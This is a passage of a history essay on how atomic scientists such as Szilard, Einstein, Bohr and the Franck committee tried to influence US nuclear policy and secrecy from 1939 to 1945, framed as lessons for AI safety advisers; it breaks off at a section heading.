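# Atomic scientists and the nuclear security state: what their advice achieved, what it cost, and what it teaches AI safety advisers

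## Nuclear weapons, secrecy and scientific advice

The atomic scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who built nuclear weapons or advised governments about them. From 1939 onward, many tried to influence what governments did with the weapons. Some wanted international control or no bombs at all, while others wanted more powerful bombs than the military had requested. Nearly all had to deal with the security state, meaning the military, intelligence and weapons agencies with their secrecy rules and budgets. Their record spans the Cold War and now interests some of the AI researchers who advise defence and intelligence officials about a technology they consider dangerous.

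### How the weapons work

Nuclear weapons get their energy from the nuclei of atoms. In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and splits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction keeps going only if enough material, called the critical mass, is packed closely enough together. The Hiroshima bomb shot one piece of uranium at another, so that two pieces too small to explode alone formed a critical mass (Union of Concerned Scientists, *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, 2016). Modern weapons instead use chemical explosives to squeeze a single ball of metal, because denser material has a smaller critical mass.

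In fusion, by contrast, light nuclei, in practice forms of hydrogen, join and release energy. They do so only at enormous temperature and pressure, and a hydrogen bomb (also called a thermonuclear weapon) uses a fission explosion to supply both. The United States set off the first one on 1 November 1952, with a force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. That was about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, based on the figures in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Some physicists who had helped to build the fission bomb objected to the hydrogen bomb because it would be so much more powerful.

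A bomb programme needs both people who understand the physics and an industry to make the fuel, and in 1939 governments had neither. Uranium-235, one possible fuel, makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest is slow and very expensive. Plutonium, another fuel, has to be made in a reactor.

### Why governments needed the physicists

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. By March 1939 experimenters had found that each fission released two or three neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Most of the people who understood what this implied worked in universities, and many of those in America were refugees from Europe. Officials had no staff who could check the claim.

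The US government depended on scientists even for the first decisions about secrecy. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back their fission results in case German scientists used them. The government's new Advisory Committee on Uranium had no interest in controlling such papers. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a detailed history of the secrecy rules, an admiral at a meeting in April 1940 suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. They had already done so in part. One of the papers they withheld showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Nobody can know what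 they would have done with the American figure, but Quist thinks their programme might have looked significantly different.

This leverage did not last. Once the factories existed and thousands of people knew how to run them, officials had other experts to ask. After the war, Congress gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. Individual physicists could still be very useful to the government, but it no longer needed any particular one to tell it that a bomb was possible.

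### Clearances and compartments

Two secrecy rules, security clearance and compartmentalisation, shaped almost everything scientific advisers could do. A security clearance is government permission to see secret information, and the government can withdraw it. Compartmentalisation limits even cleared people to the secrets their own task requires.

Civilians introduced the compartmentalisation that scientists who worked on the wartime bomb often blamed on the army. The National Defense Research Committee, which the engineer Vannevar Bush chaired from June 1940, adopted the rule before the army had any part in bomb work. Its members were mostly leading scientists and research administrators, and they needed to convince officers that professors could keep a secret. The committee's secretary later judged such rigid separation unnecessary, though he thought it had probably made the armed services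 more willing to share their own secrets.

The army took over in 1942 and formed the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, enforced the rule much more strictly. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was an exception because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where senior scientists could discuss the whole problem. Many workers elsewhere learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima.

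Leaks happened despite the rules, and the project's own security history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The official account in *The Manhattan Project* calls it an overwhelming advantage that secrecy let managers make decisions with little regard for normal political considerations. That helps someone running a crash programme, but it also removes most of the people with whom a scientist could raise doubts about the programme's purpose. Someone who sees only one piece of the work is also badly placed to object to the whole.

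After the war, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the clearance system law. It required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone seeking access to nuclear secrets. Because the reports covered associations, a scientist who kept every secret could still have trouble over his friends, his relatives or a political meeting he had attended in the 1930s. Such associations were part of what Oppenheimer faced at his hearing in 1954.

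### Information that is born secret

In the United States, the 1946 Act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Specialists call restricted data "born classified", and officials decide only whether to declassify it.

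The first draft of the bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, was milder. It would have left basic nuclear science free while restricting the related technical information. Legislators then found that they could not draw a clear line between the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage arrived early in 1946, and the committee added the secrecy provision in April, according to the timeline in Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). The final law allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

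The rule reaches private citizens too. A physicist with no clearance and no government contract, working from published books, could in principle write something that he may not show to anyone, or perhaps even keep. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed. In 1979 another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused to drop an article on the same subject. The government won a preliminary injunction, then abandoned the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over restricted data against a private party who would not comply, so the courts have never settled how far the rule extends. A scientist who wanted to argue in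 public about a weapon had to decide which facts he could use under that uncertainty.

### The institutions

A few institutions recur in this history. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran US nuclear weapons work from 1947 to 1975. The president appointed the nine outside scientists on its General Advisory Committee (GAC), which Oppenheimer chaired until 1952. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised the White House from 1957 to 1973. Three weapons laboratories did the design work: Los Alamos, a rival at Livermore in California from 1952, and Sandia, which engineered the non-nuclear parts.

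| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb |
| 1940 | American physicists set up a system to review fission papers before publication |
| 1942 | The US Army takes charge of the bomb project |
| 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August |
| 1946 | Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act |
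| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950 | President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 1952 | The United States tests its first hydrogen bomb |
| 1954 | The AEC denies Oppenheimer his clearance |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches the Sputnik satellite; President Eisenhower sets up PSAC; scientists from rival states hold the first Pugwash conference |
| 1960 | A group of academic physicists forms JASON to study problems for the Pentagon |
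| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop all nuclear tests except those underground |
| 1972 | The two superpowers sign a treaty limiting missile defence |
| 1973 | President Nixon abolishes PSAC |
| 1983 | President Reagan announces the missile defence programme that critics call Star Wars |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

### What the scientists tried

A scientist who wanted to change nuclear policy had roughly seven options. He could warn the government about something officials had not yet noticed. If he had access, meaning a cleared and recognised way to reach officials and secret information, he could advise from inside and keep the argument out of the newspapers. He could go public, as many did in the fight of 1945 and 1946 over who would control atomic energy, when scientists "became political activists", according to the National WWII Museum's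 *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. He could argue for stronger weapons, believing they would make his country safer. He could leave the size of the arsenal to others and work on making the weapons safer, so that a fire or a disobedient officer could not set one off. He could talk to the rival's scientists and look for agreements both governments might accept. Or he could quit the work or refuse to join it.

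Nobody had to choose one for life. Szilard tried several of them before the war was over.

### How to tell whether advice mattered

Memoirs and tributes tend to credit scientists with any good decision that came after they spoke. A stricter standard counts influence only where a decision would have gone differently without the scientists' advice or pressure. Four questions, asked in order, help to apply it:

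1. Did the scientists reach the person who made the decision?
2. Did that person hear them, in the sense of taking in what they said and weighing it?
3. Did the decision match their advice?
4. Would it have gone the same way without them?

The Atomic Energy Act set up the General Advisory Committee (GAC) to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on scientific and technical matters, but gave it no right of appeal to the president. The military did have a way to appeal. If officers on the Military Liaison Committee objected to something the AEC was doing, they could go to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the objection to the president. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) notes that the Act also left open how the GAC should get its information and which issues it should take up. The President's Science Advisory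 Committee (PSAC) was much closer to the president. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes it as eighteen scientists and engineers who met in Washington for two days a month, partly so that the White House could check the sometimes self-serving recommendations of its own agencies.

A meeting with the president can still be just for show. The same book's chapter on *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974) observes that a leader with a large technical staff rarely needs outside physicists for the facts. Sometimes he wants their independent judgement, and sometimes he wants to be able to say that he consulted eminent scientists. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) described how the executive branch exploited its advisers for political advantage while concealing much of what they had told it. Answering the second question therefore requires more evidence than a record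 that a meeting took place.

The fourth question is the hardest, and an invented case shows why answering the first three is not enough. Suppose a defence secretary must decide whether to build a nuclear torpedo. In March he invites five physicists to brief him. They tell him the explosion would probably sink the submarine that fired it, and advise him to drop the project. He questions them closely for two hours, and in June he drops it. The physicists believe they stopped a bad weapon, and they are right as far as the first three questions go.

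But suppose also that in January the navy had told the secretary it would rather spend the money on more submarines, and that his budget office had already cut the torpedo from the next year's plan. The project was already over when the physicists arrived, so the fourth answer is also yes, which here means that they had no influence. Now suppose instead that the navy wanted the torpedo, the plan included money for it, and the secretary's diary shows that he was ready to approve it until the day he met the physicists. The advice and the decision are the same, but this time the physicists probably did stop a weapon.

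The third question can also lead us to underestimate the advisers' influence. If the briefing had alarmed the secretary into ordering twenty torpedoes instead of two hundred, the physicists would have changed his decision even though he ignored their advice to cancel.

Answering the fourth question for a real decision requires knowing what the other powerful people involved wanted, when the decision-maker made up his mind, and what reasons he gave in private. The papers that record this often stay classified longest. The government released the Manhattan Project's own history of its security and intelligence work only in 2014, almost seventy years after the events.

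## Warning the government: the Einstein–Szilard letter

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave the best argument for telling a government about a terrible weapon. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they acknowledged that they had no evidence Germany was building a uranium bomb, but noted that German scientists could read the same published papers. Since no shelter would protect people on a large scale, they argued, the most effective reply to such a bomb was the threat of another one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They concluded that Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

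This is an argument for insurance, and it holds even if there is only a modest chance that the enemy is working on a bomb. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, had made the same point a year earlier. When his colleague Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, meaning ten per cent, Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

But a warning can also push a government into building a weapon that its enemy has no serious plan to build, and the person who gives the warning may have no say in what happens next. Leo Szilard ran into both problems.

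### The secret patent

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he had some idea of what a chain reaction might lead to. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent, and he later assigned the part about chain reactions to the British Admiralty. Szilard (1968) wrote in *Reminiscences* that this was the only way to keep it from becoming public.

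The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted attention. In 2014 he suggested to the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard hoped military reviewers would take the idea seriously enough to pay for research (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). They did not, understandably, because the patent described what would follow if some element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and Szilard had no such element. He suspected beryllium, then indium, and was wrong both times. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. In January he heard that Hahn and Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin, and he cabled London to cancel his letter.

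### Trying to stop publication

Nobody yet knew whether splitting uranium released the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America keep it secret if uranium did release them. He then borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium for an experiment to find out. On the afternoon of 3 March, he and Walter Zinn, a colleague at Columbia, detected the neutrons.

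Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them. Fermi thought the secrecy was a mistake but agreed to follow the majority. They were still discussing it when they learned that Joliot's team had sent its own results to *Nature*. Szilard still wanted to keep the papers back, since Joliot would be at a disadvantage if the Americans could read his results and he could not read theirs. George Pegram, who headed the physics department, decided to publish, partly because Rabi had reported that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. The physicist knew only because Szilard had told him under a pledge of secrecy.

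Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), says the study concluded that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes. So the first attempt at secrecy failed where it mattered most. A later attempt went better. When Szilard proposed in 1940 to withhold the graphite measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Grace judged that, averaged over the ways things might have gone, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat. But the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons that his efforts may not have mattered.

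Wellerstein considers this campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the physicists' self-censorship gradually became the government's secrecy system. Szilard soon came into conflict with that system.

### The letter and the first $6,000

In July 1939 Szilard's calculations on a chain reaction in graphite and uranium looked promising, and he and his friend Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove out to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw the implications and agreed to write to a Belgian minister.

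The plan changed when an acquaintance sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to carry a letter to the president himself. Szilard had reason to agree. In March Fermi had cautiously explained uranium to the navy, and afterwards one of its advisers telephoned a physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July the navy told Szilard it had almost no way to fund such work.

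Szilard drafted a long letter and a short one because he was unsure how much the president would read. Einstein chose the long one, dated 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He wrote that a chain reaction might soon be possible but that a bomb was "much less certain" (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He imagined a bomb that could be carried by boat and destroy a port. As a sign of German interest, he mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

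Two months passed before Sachs saw the president in October, and in that time war broke out in Europe. Szilard and his friends had been getting ready to look for another messenger. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt told his aide, "This requires action!" On 19 October he wrote to thank Einstein and tell him that he had set up a board to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*).

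This Advisory Committee on Uranium met two days later under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's approval and to raise the money elsewhere. When the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much he needed, he said $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 including later experiments. Adamson replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner said politely that in that case perhaps someone should reconsider the army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

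According to Smyth's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the first transfer of funds, $6,000, was reported on 20 February 1940. As Szilard remembered it, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

Szilard tried again, with more pressure. Although he had begged his colleagues not to publish, he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a graphite reactor, and Einstein told the White House, through Sachs, that it would appear unless someone held it up. That got the committee to meet again in April. In June Briggs called together a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and told them at the start that he would dissolve it when the meeting ended. His reason was that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and the idea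 failed, and it would look bad to have relied on men who had not been citizens for long. Wigner wrote back that he would gladly help with any defence matter except uranium.

### What moved the programme in 1941

By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. American reviewers thought a bomb was possible in theory but doubted that anyone would build one soon.

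In Britain, Frisch and Peierls had reached a different answer. They calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of nearly pure uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. Their estimate of a pound was far too low, but even a much larger amount would fit in an aircraft. According to The National Archives' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, their memorandum helped bring about a government committee codenamed MAUD. The committee's report of July 1941 set out specific plans for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. *The Manhattan Project* credits the report with helping the American effort turn the corner.

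Briggs received the British report but did not share it, according to Wellerstein. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, came to the United States to find out what had happened and spent his visit persuading American scientists of the report's findings. One of them was Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research and could get a meeting with the president. On 9 October 1941, Bush told Roosevelt what the British had found, what a bomb might cost and how uncertain it all was. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before starting production. In *Present Status and Future Program* (December 1942), Bush asked for at least $315 million, more than 50,000 times the first grant.

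### How much did the letter cause?

Roosevelt received the letter, understood it, and did roughly what it asked. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the bomb would quite possibly have come at the same time without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and the navy's own laboratory was looking into it. Bush's research organisation would probably have set up a uranium committee in 1940 if none had existed. Grace found no sign that Roosevelt's uranium committee caused the later acceleration.

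The Nuclear Museum calls the letter "vital", and a Department of Energy history describes Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein agrees that the decisions came in that order, but the order alone does not show that the first was necessary. The better argument for the letter is that the committee paid for the graphite measurements and kept physicists working on uranium when they might otherwise have moved to other war work. But it also turned its best people away because they were foreign, and held on to the British report without acting on it. The letter probably had little effect on when the bomb was built.

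Warning governments looks more effective judged by the example of Frisch and Peierls. They were also refugees with no power, but they told a country already at war how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how to separate it. Physicists in the United States were badly placed to do the same. Szilard recalled that Harold Urey, who was working on uranium separation, was under orders not to discuss uranium-235 with him or Fermi, so nobody combined what they knew.

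American reviewers might have reached the British conclusion on their own, since new measurements were making them more hopeful by September 1941. But some of them had been talking to Oliphant, and Bush went to Roosevelt before their final review was ready. The British warning seems to have saved months at least.

Einstein's letter is well known partly because the government wanted it to be. Wellerstein notes that officials slipped copies of it into many early editions of Smyth's history. Einstein was a famous pacifist, so if he had thought the bomb necessary, it was harder for anyone else to object.

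### Who decided

At the October meeting Roosevelt restricted policy discussions to himself, Vice-President Wallace, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard. The group included none of the physicists who had warned the government.

Bush considered asking Einstein for help with a problem in separating uranium but decided against it, partly because Einstein had a thick FBI file and partly because his style of physics did not suit practical problems. Szilard stayed on the project. He moved to Chicago in 1942 with the title of chief physicist and helped Fermi build the first reactor. But in early 1945, when he wanted to discuss what the bomb was for, the president was the only person outside the project he felt sure he was allowed to approach.

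### Was there a race?

The émigrés thought Germany had a two-year lead and might have a weapon by 1942 or 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum. They had some grounds for worry, since Germans had discovered fission and by April 1940 there were reports that a large part of a leading Berlin institute had turned to uranium research. But hardly anyone had checked how far the German work had got. In March 1942 Bush told the president that they might be in a race, but that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had "taken no definite steps toward finding out" (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942).

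Three months later Germany gave up on an industrial effort to build a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. Small-scale research went on but never came close to producing a bomb. Bush, who feared German competition, asked for his $315 million half a year after Germany had given up. Some Allied scientists learned of Germany's decision only in late 1944, and one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos.

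Haydn Belfield (2022), a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Are you really in a race?* that Szilard had joined a race that did not exist, and that Daniel Ellsberg did the same in the late 1950s. Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy America's bombers on the ground, and they pressed for a rapid American build-up to close the "missile gap". In 1961 a secret intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The army and navy had doubted the gap all along, but officials sidelined them, and secrecy kept the new figure from the public. Belfield warns AI researchers that people who fear AI may one day back a crash programme against a rival who is not running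 one.

The most serious reply came from a commenter named Christian, who objected that Belfield had left out what would have happened if the fears had been correct. A murderous regime might have had the world's only atomic bombs, and Christian thought that, given this possibility, the scientists had decided rightly on what they knew. Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that they were arguably right to begin, and *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says so too. But he still thought that better information in 1942 or 1943 would have been very valuable, and he objected that the build-up continued even after the truth came out.

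Another commenter, Stefan, objected that two chosen cases cannot show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. American officials had underestimated the Soviet Union, guessing that it would need about a decade to build its first bomb when it took four years. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to measure how common such mistakes are.

Christian's point seems right about 1939 and 1940, when research cost a few thousand dollars and nobody could rule out a German bomb. It is weaker for late 1942. Insurance against a German bomb is worth less if Germany is not trying to build one, and by then the work had become expensive enough to justify a serious attempt to find out whether it was. Frisch and Peierls had suggested checking German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method.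 They feared that a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, but the American plants turned out to be enormous.

A third commenter, Pablo, was more troubled by what happened after the scientists learned the truth. Many had said they joined because of Germany, but almost none left when that reason disappeared. Szilard stayed too. In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he began asking colleagues in Chicago what they were still working for, and then looked for a way to ask the president the same question.

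## Advising and objecting in secret: the bomb decision of 1945

The physicist Niels Bohr had already found a way to reach the president by the time Szilard went looking for one. Bohr, who had worked out the first quantum theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and joined the British team working on the bomb. He thought the Soviet Union's allies should tell it about the weapon before they used it. If it found out afterwards, he expected trust between them to collapse, along with any chance of agreeing to control the bomb together.

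### Bohr's two meetings

Bohr discreetly approached Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to the president and reported back that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill, and that Bohr should take that message to London. Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and the meeting was a disaster, as Aaserud recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. The president of the Royal Society had worried beforehand about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill talked to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things, and Bohr seems never to have finished making his case.

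Back in America, Bohr set out his views for Roosevelt in a memorandum that July, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). Without some agreement on control, he argued, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". Roosevelt saw him on 26 August, praised his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

Three weeks later the two leaders wrote down their answer at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. The text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* begins by rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control. It ends by ordering enquiries about Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined.

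The suspicion arose because Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old colleague of Bohr's, had invited him to Moscow, and because Frankfurter knew about the bomb without clearance. Bohr had worked with the British Secret Service on his letter declining Kapitza's invitation. On 22 September, Roosevelt called in Vannevar Bush and asked how far Bohr was trusted and how Frankfurter had found out. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr.

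Bohr had reached the only two people who could have done what he asked, but it is doubtful that his message was conveyed accurately. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, understood Bohr to be proposing that the bomb be used as a threat against Germany and that Britain and America control it after the war to keep the peace. Bohr had proposed nearly the opposite. Bush would probably have liked Bohr's actual proposal, since on 30 September he and James Conant warned Stimson, the secretary of war, that the secret would not last, that an arms race might follow, and that nations would need to exchange information and inspect each other's work.

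Einstein suggested bypassing the politicians by writing to leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused because doing so would have broken the wartime security rules.

### The Interim Committee

Szilard had less luck than Bohr. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities and set them off later, and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, this time asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). Szilard then approached President Truman and got an appointment with James Byrnes, Truman's choice for his next secretary of state. Szilard wanted to talk about an international agreement. As he remembered it, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that having the bomb would make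 the Russians "more manageable".

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which was about to give the official advice. Henry Stimson had set it up in May with Truman's approval, and he chaired it. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Stimson's assistant George Harrison, and two senior officials, Ralph Bard of the navy and William Clayton of the State Department. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised them: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked.

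On 31 May the committee and the Panel spent the whole day discussing the bomb, including how long its secret would last and what to tell the Soviet Union. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Lawrence suggested showing Japan what the bomb could do before using it on a target. The group discussed his idea over lunch and rejected it. OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a US Department of Energy history, lists the objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would remove the shock of surprise.

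The next day the members accepted Byrnes's recommendation that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

A committee of officers and scientists had already been choosing targets for weeks. At a meeting in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May, it had put Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top of its list. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) records a Dr Stearns as present, apparently the J. C. Stearns who joined the Chicago objectors a month later.

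### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton returned to Chicago and briefed his senior staff on 2 June. Byers thinks he left out that the committee was recommending immediate use, but according to other histories, he reported its findings. Seven of his scientists then formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany when Hitler took power, and finished a report in nine days. Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, drafted most of it. The members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium.

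The Chicago scientists had time to do this because their main job was finished. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), almost twenty years later, General Groves still held it against them, saying that they were less busy than the others and had time for "academic" discussions.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by arguing that America could not keep the bomb a secret. Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and the Russians had understood their importance by 1940. America could not monopolize the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely have some. They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

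The committee also argued that winning an arms race would not make America safe. More and bigger bombs would not stop an enemy from striking first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities in advance. American industry and population were unusually concentrated, so the committee thought that destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would stagger the country. The only defence it could think of was to spread out the cities' people and industry, which it admitted would be extremely difficult.

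So safety had to come from an international agreement with real inspection. The committee thought other countries would want one too, because Moscow and Leningrad could also be bombed. Lack of trust might prevent an agreement, so the way the bomb was first used mattered a great deal. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, America might then use it, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

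The report's cleverer argument is for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. In that case, the committee said, America should not even demonstrate the bomb, because the race would begin "not later than the morning after". It should instead keep quiet, build up a large stockpile over the next five or six years, and leave other countries unsure whether the bomb worked. Optimists about international control should demonstrate the bomb, but on this reasoning neither they nor the pessimists had a reason to drop it on a city that summer.

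This second argument is weaker than it looks. If foreign physicists already knew the basic facts, several years of silence would not delay them much. The committee also admitted that leaks might start the race anyway and that secrecy would create distrust. The Soviet espionage revealed in 1946 suggests these concerns were justified.

The report's larger gap is that it never estimates how many soldiers might die while diplomats tried for an agreement, the first number an official in June 1945 would have asked for. Arthur Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Byers calls the complaint untrue, and the report does weigh American lives saved in the war against lives lost later.

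### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Scientific Panel's two-page report of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), acknowledged that the panel's colleagues disagreed with one another. Some wanted a demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted immediate military use because it would save American lives and because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel's four members sided with the second group and wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

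They had good reasons. The fighting on Okinawa was only just ending, and an invasion of Japan was planned for 1 November. A demonstration over an empty island might not have swayed generals who were ready to fight on the beaches. Compton added in his covering note that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like.

Franck's group could answer some of this. November was five months away, so there was time to try a demonstration first. A failed one would not have ruled out an attack, and it would have depleted the arsenal only briefly. According to a telegram that Stimson showed Truman in July (reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*), a plutonium bomb would be ready around 6 August, a second around 24 August and perhaps three more in September.

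The Panel was probably right that a demonstration would not have ended the war. Japan's leaders did not surrender after Hiroshima was destroyed, and historians still argue about how much the second bomb and the Soviet declaration of war contributed. If destroying one city was not enough by itself, bombing an empty island is unlikely to have been. Szilard came to think that the proposal for a demonstration had been a distraction. In a 1960 interview he said that threatening violence to end the war was as immoral as using it, and that America should have negotiated.

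But Franck's group had proposed the demonstration mainly to make a later agreement with the Soviet Union more likely. The Panel judged it as a way to defeat Japan and found that it would fail. The Panel also cared about relations with other countries, and recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but it never explained why a surprise attack on a city would help those relations.

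The Panel ended its report by disclaiming any "special competence" in political, social and military problems. But the four had just answered a political and military question, whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. They had no expertise on Japan and had not seen the decoded Japanese cables that officials were reading. They may also have been less united than the report suggests, since Arthur Compton later wrote that Lawrence went along only reluctantly.

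### The Chicago poll

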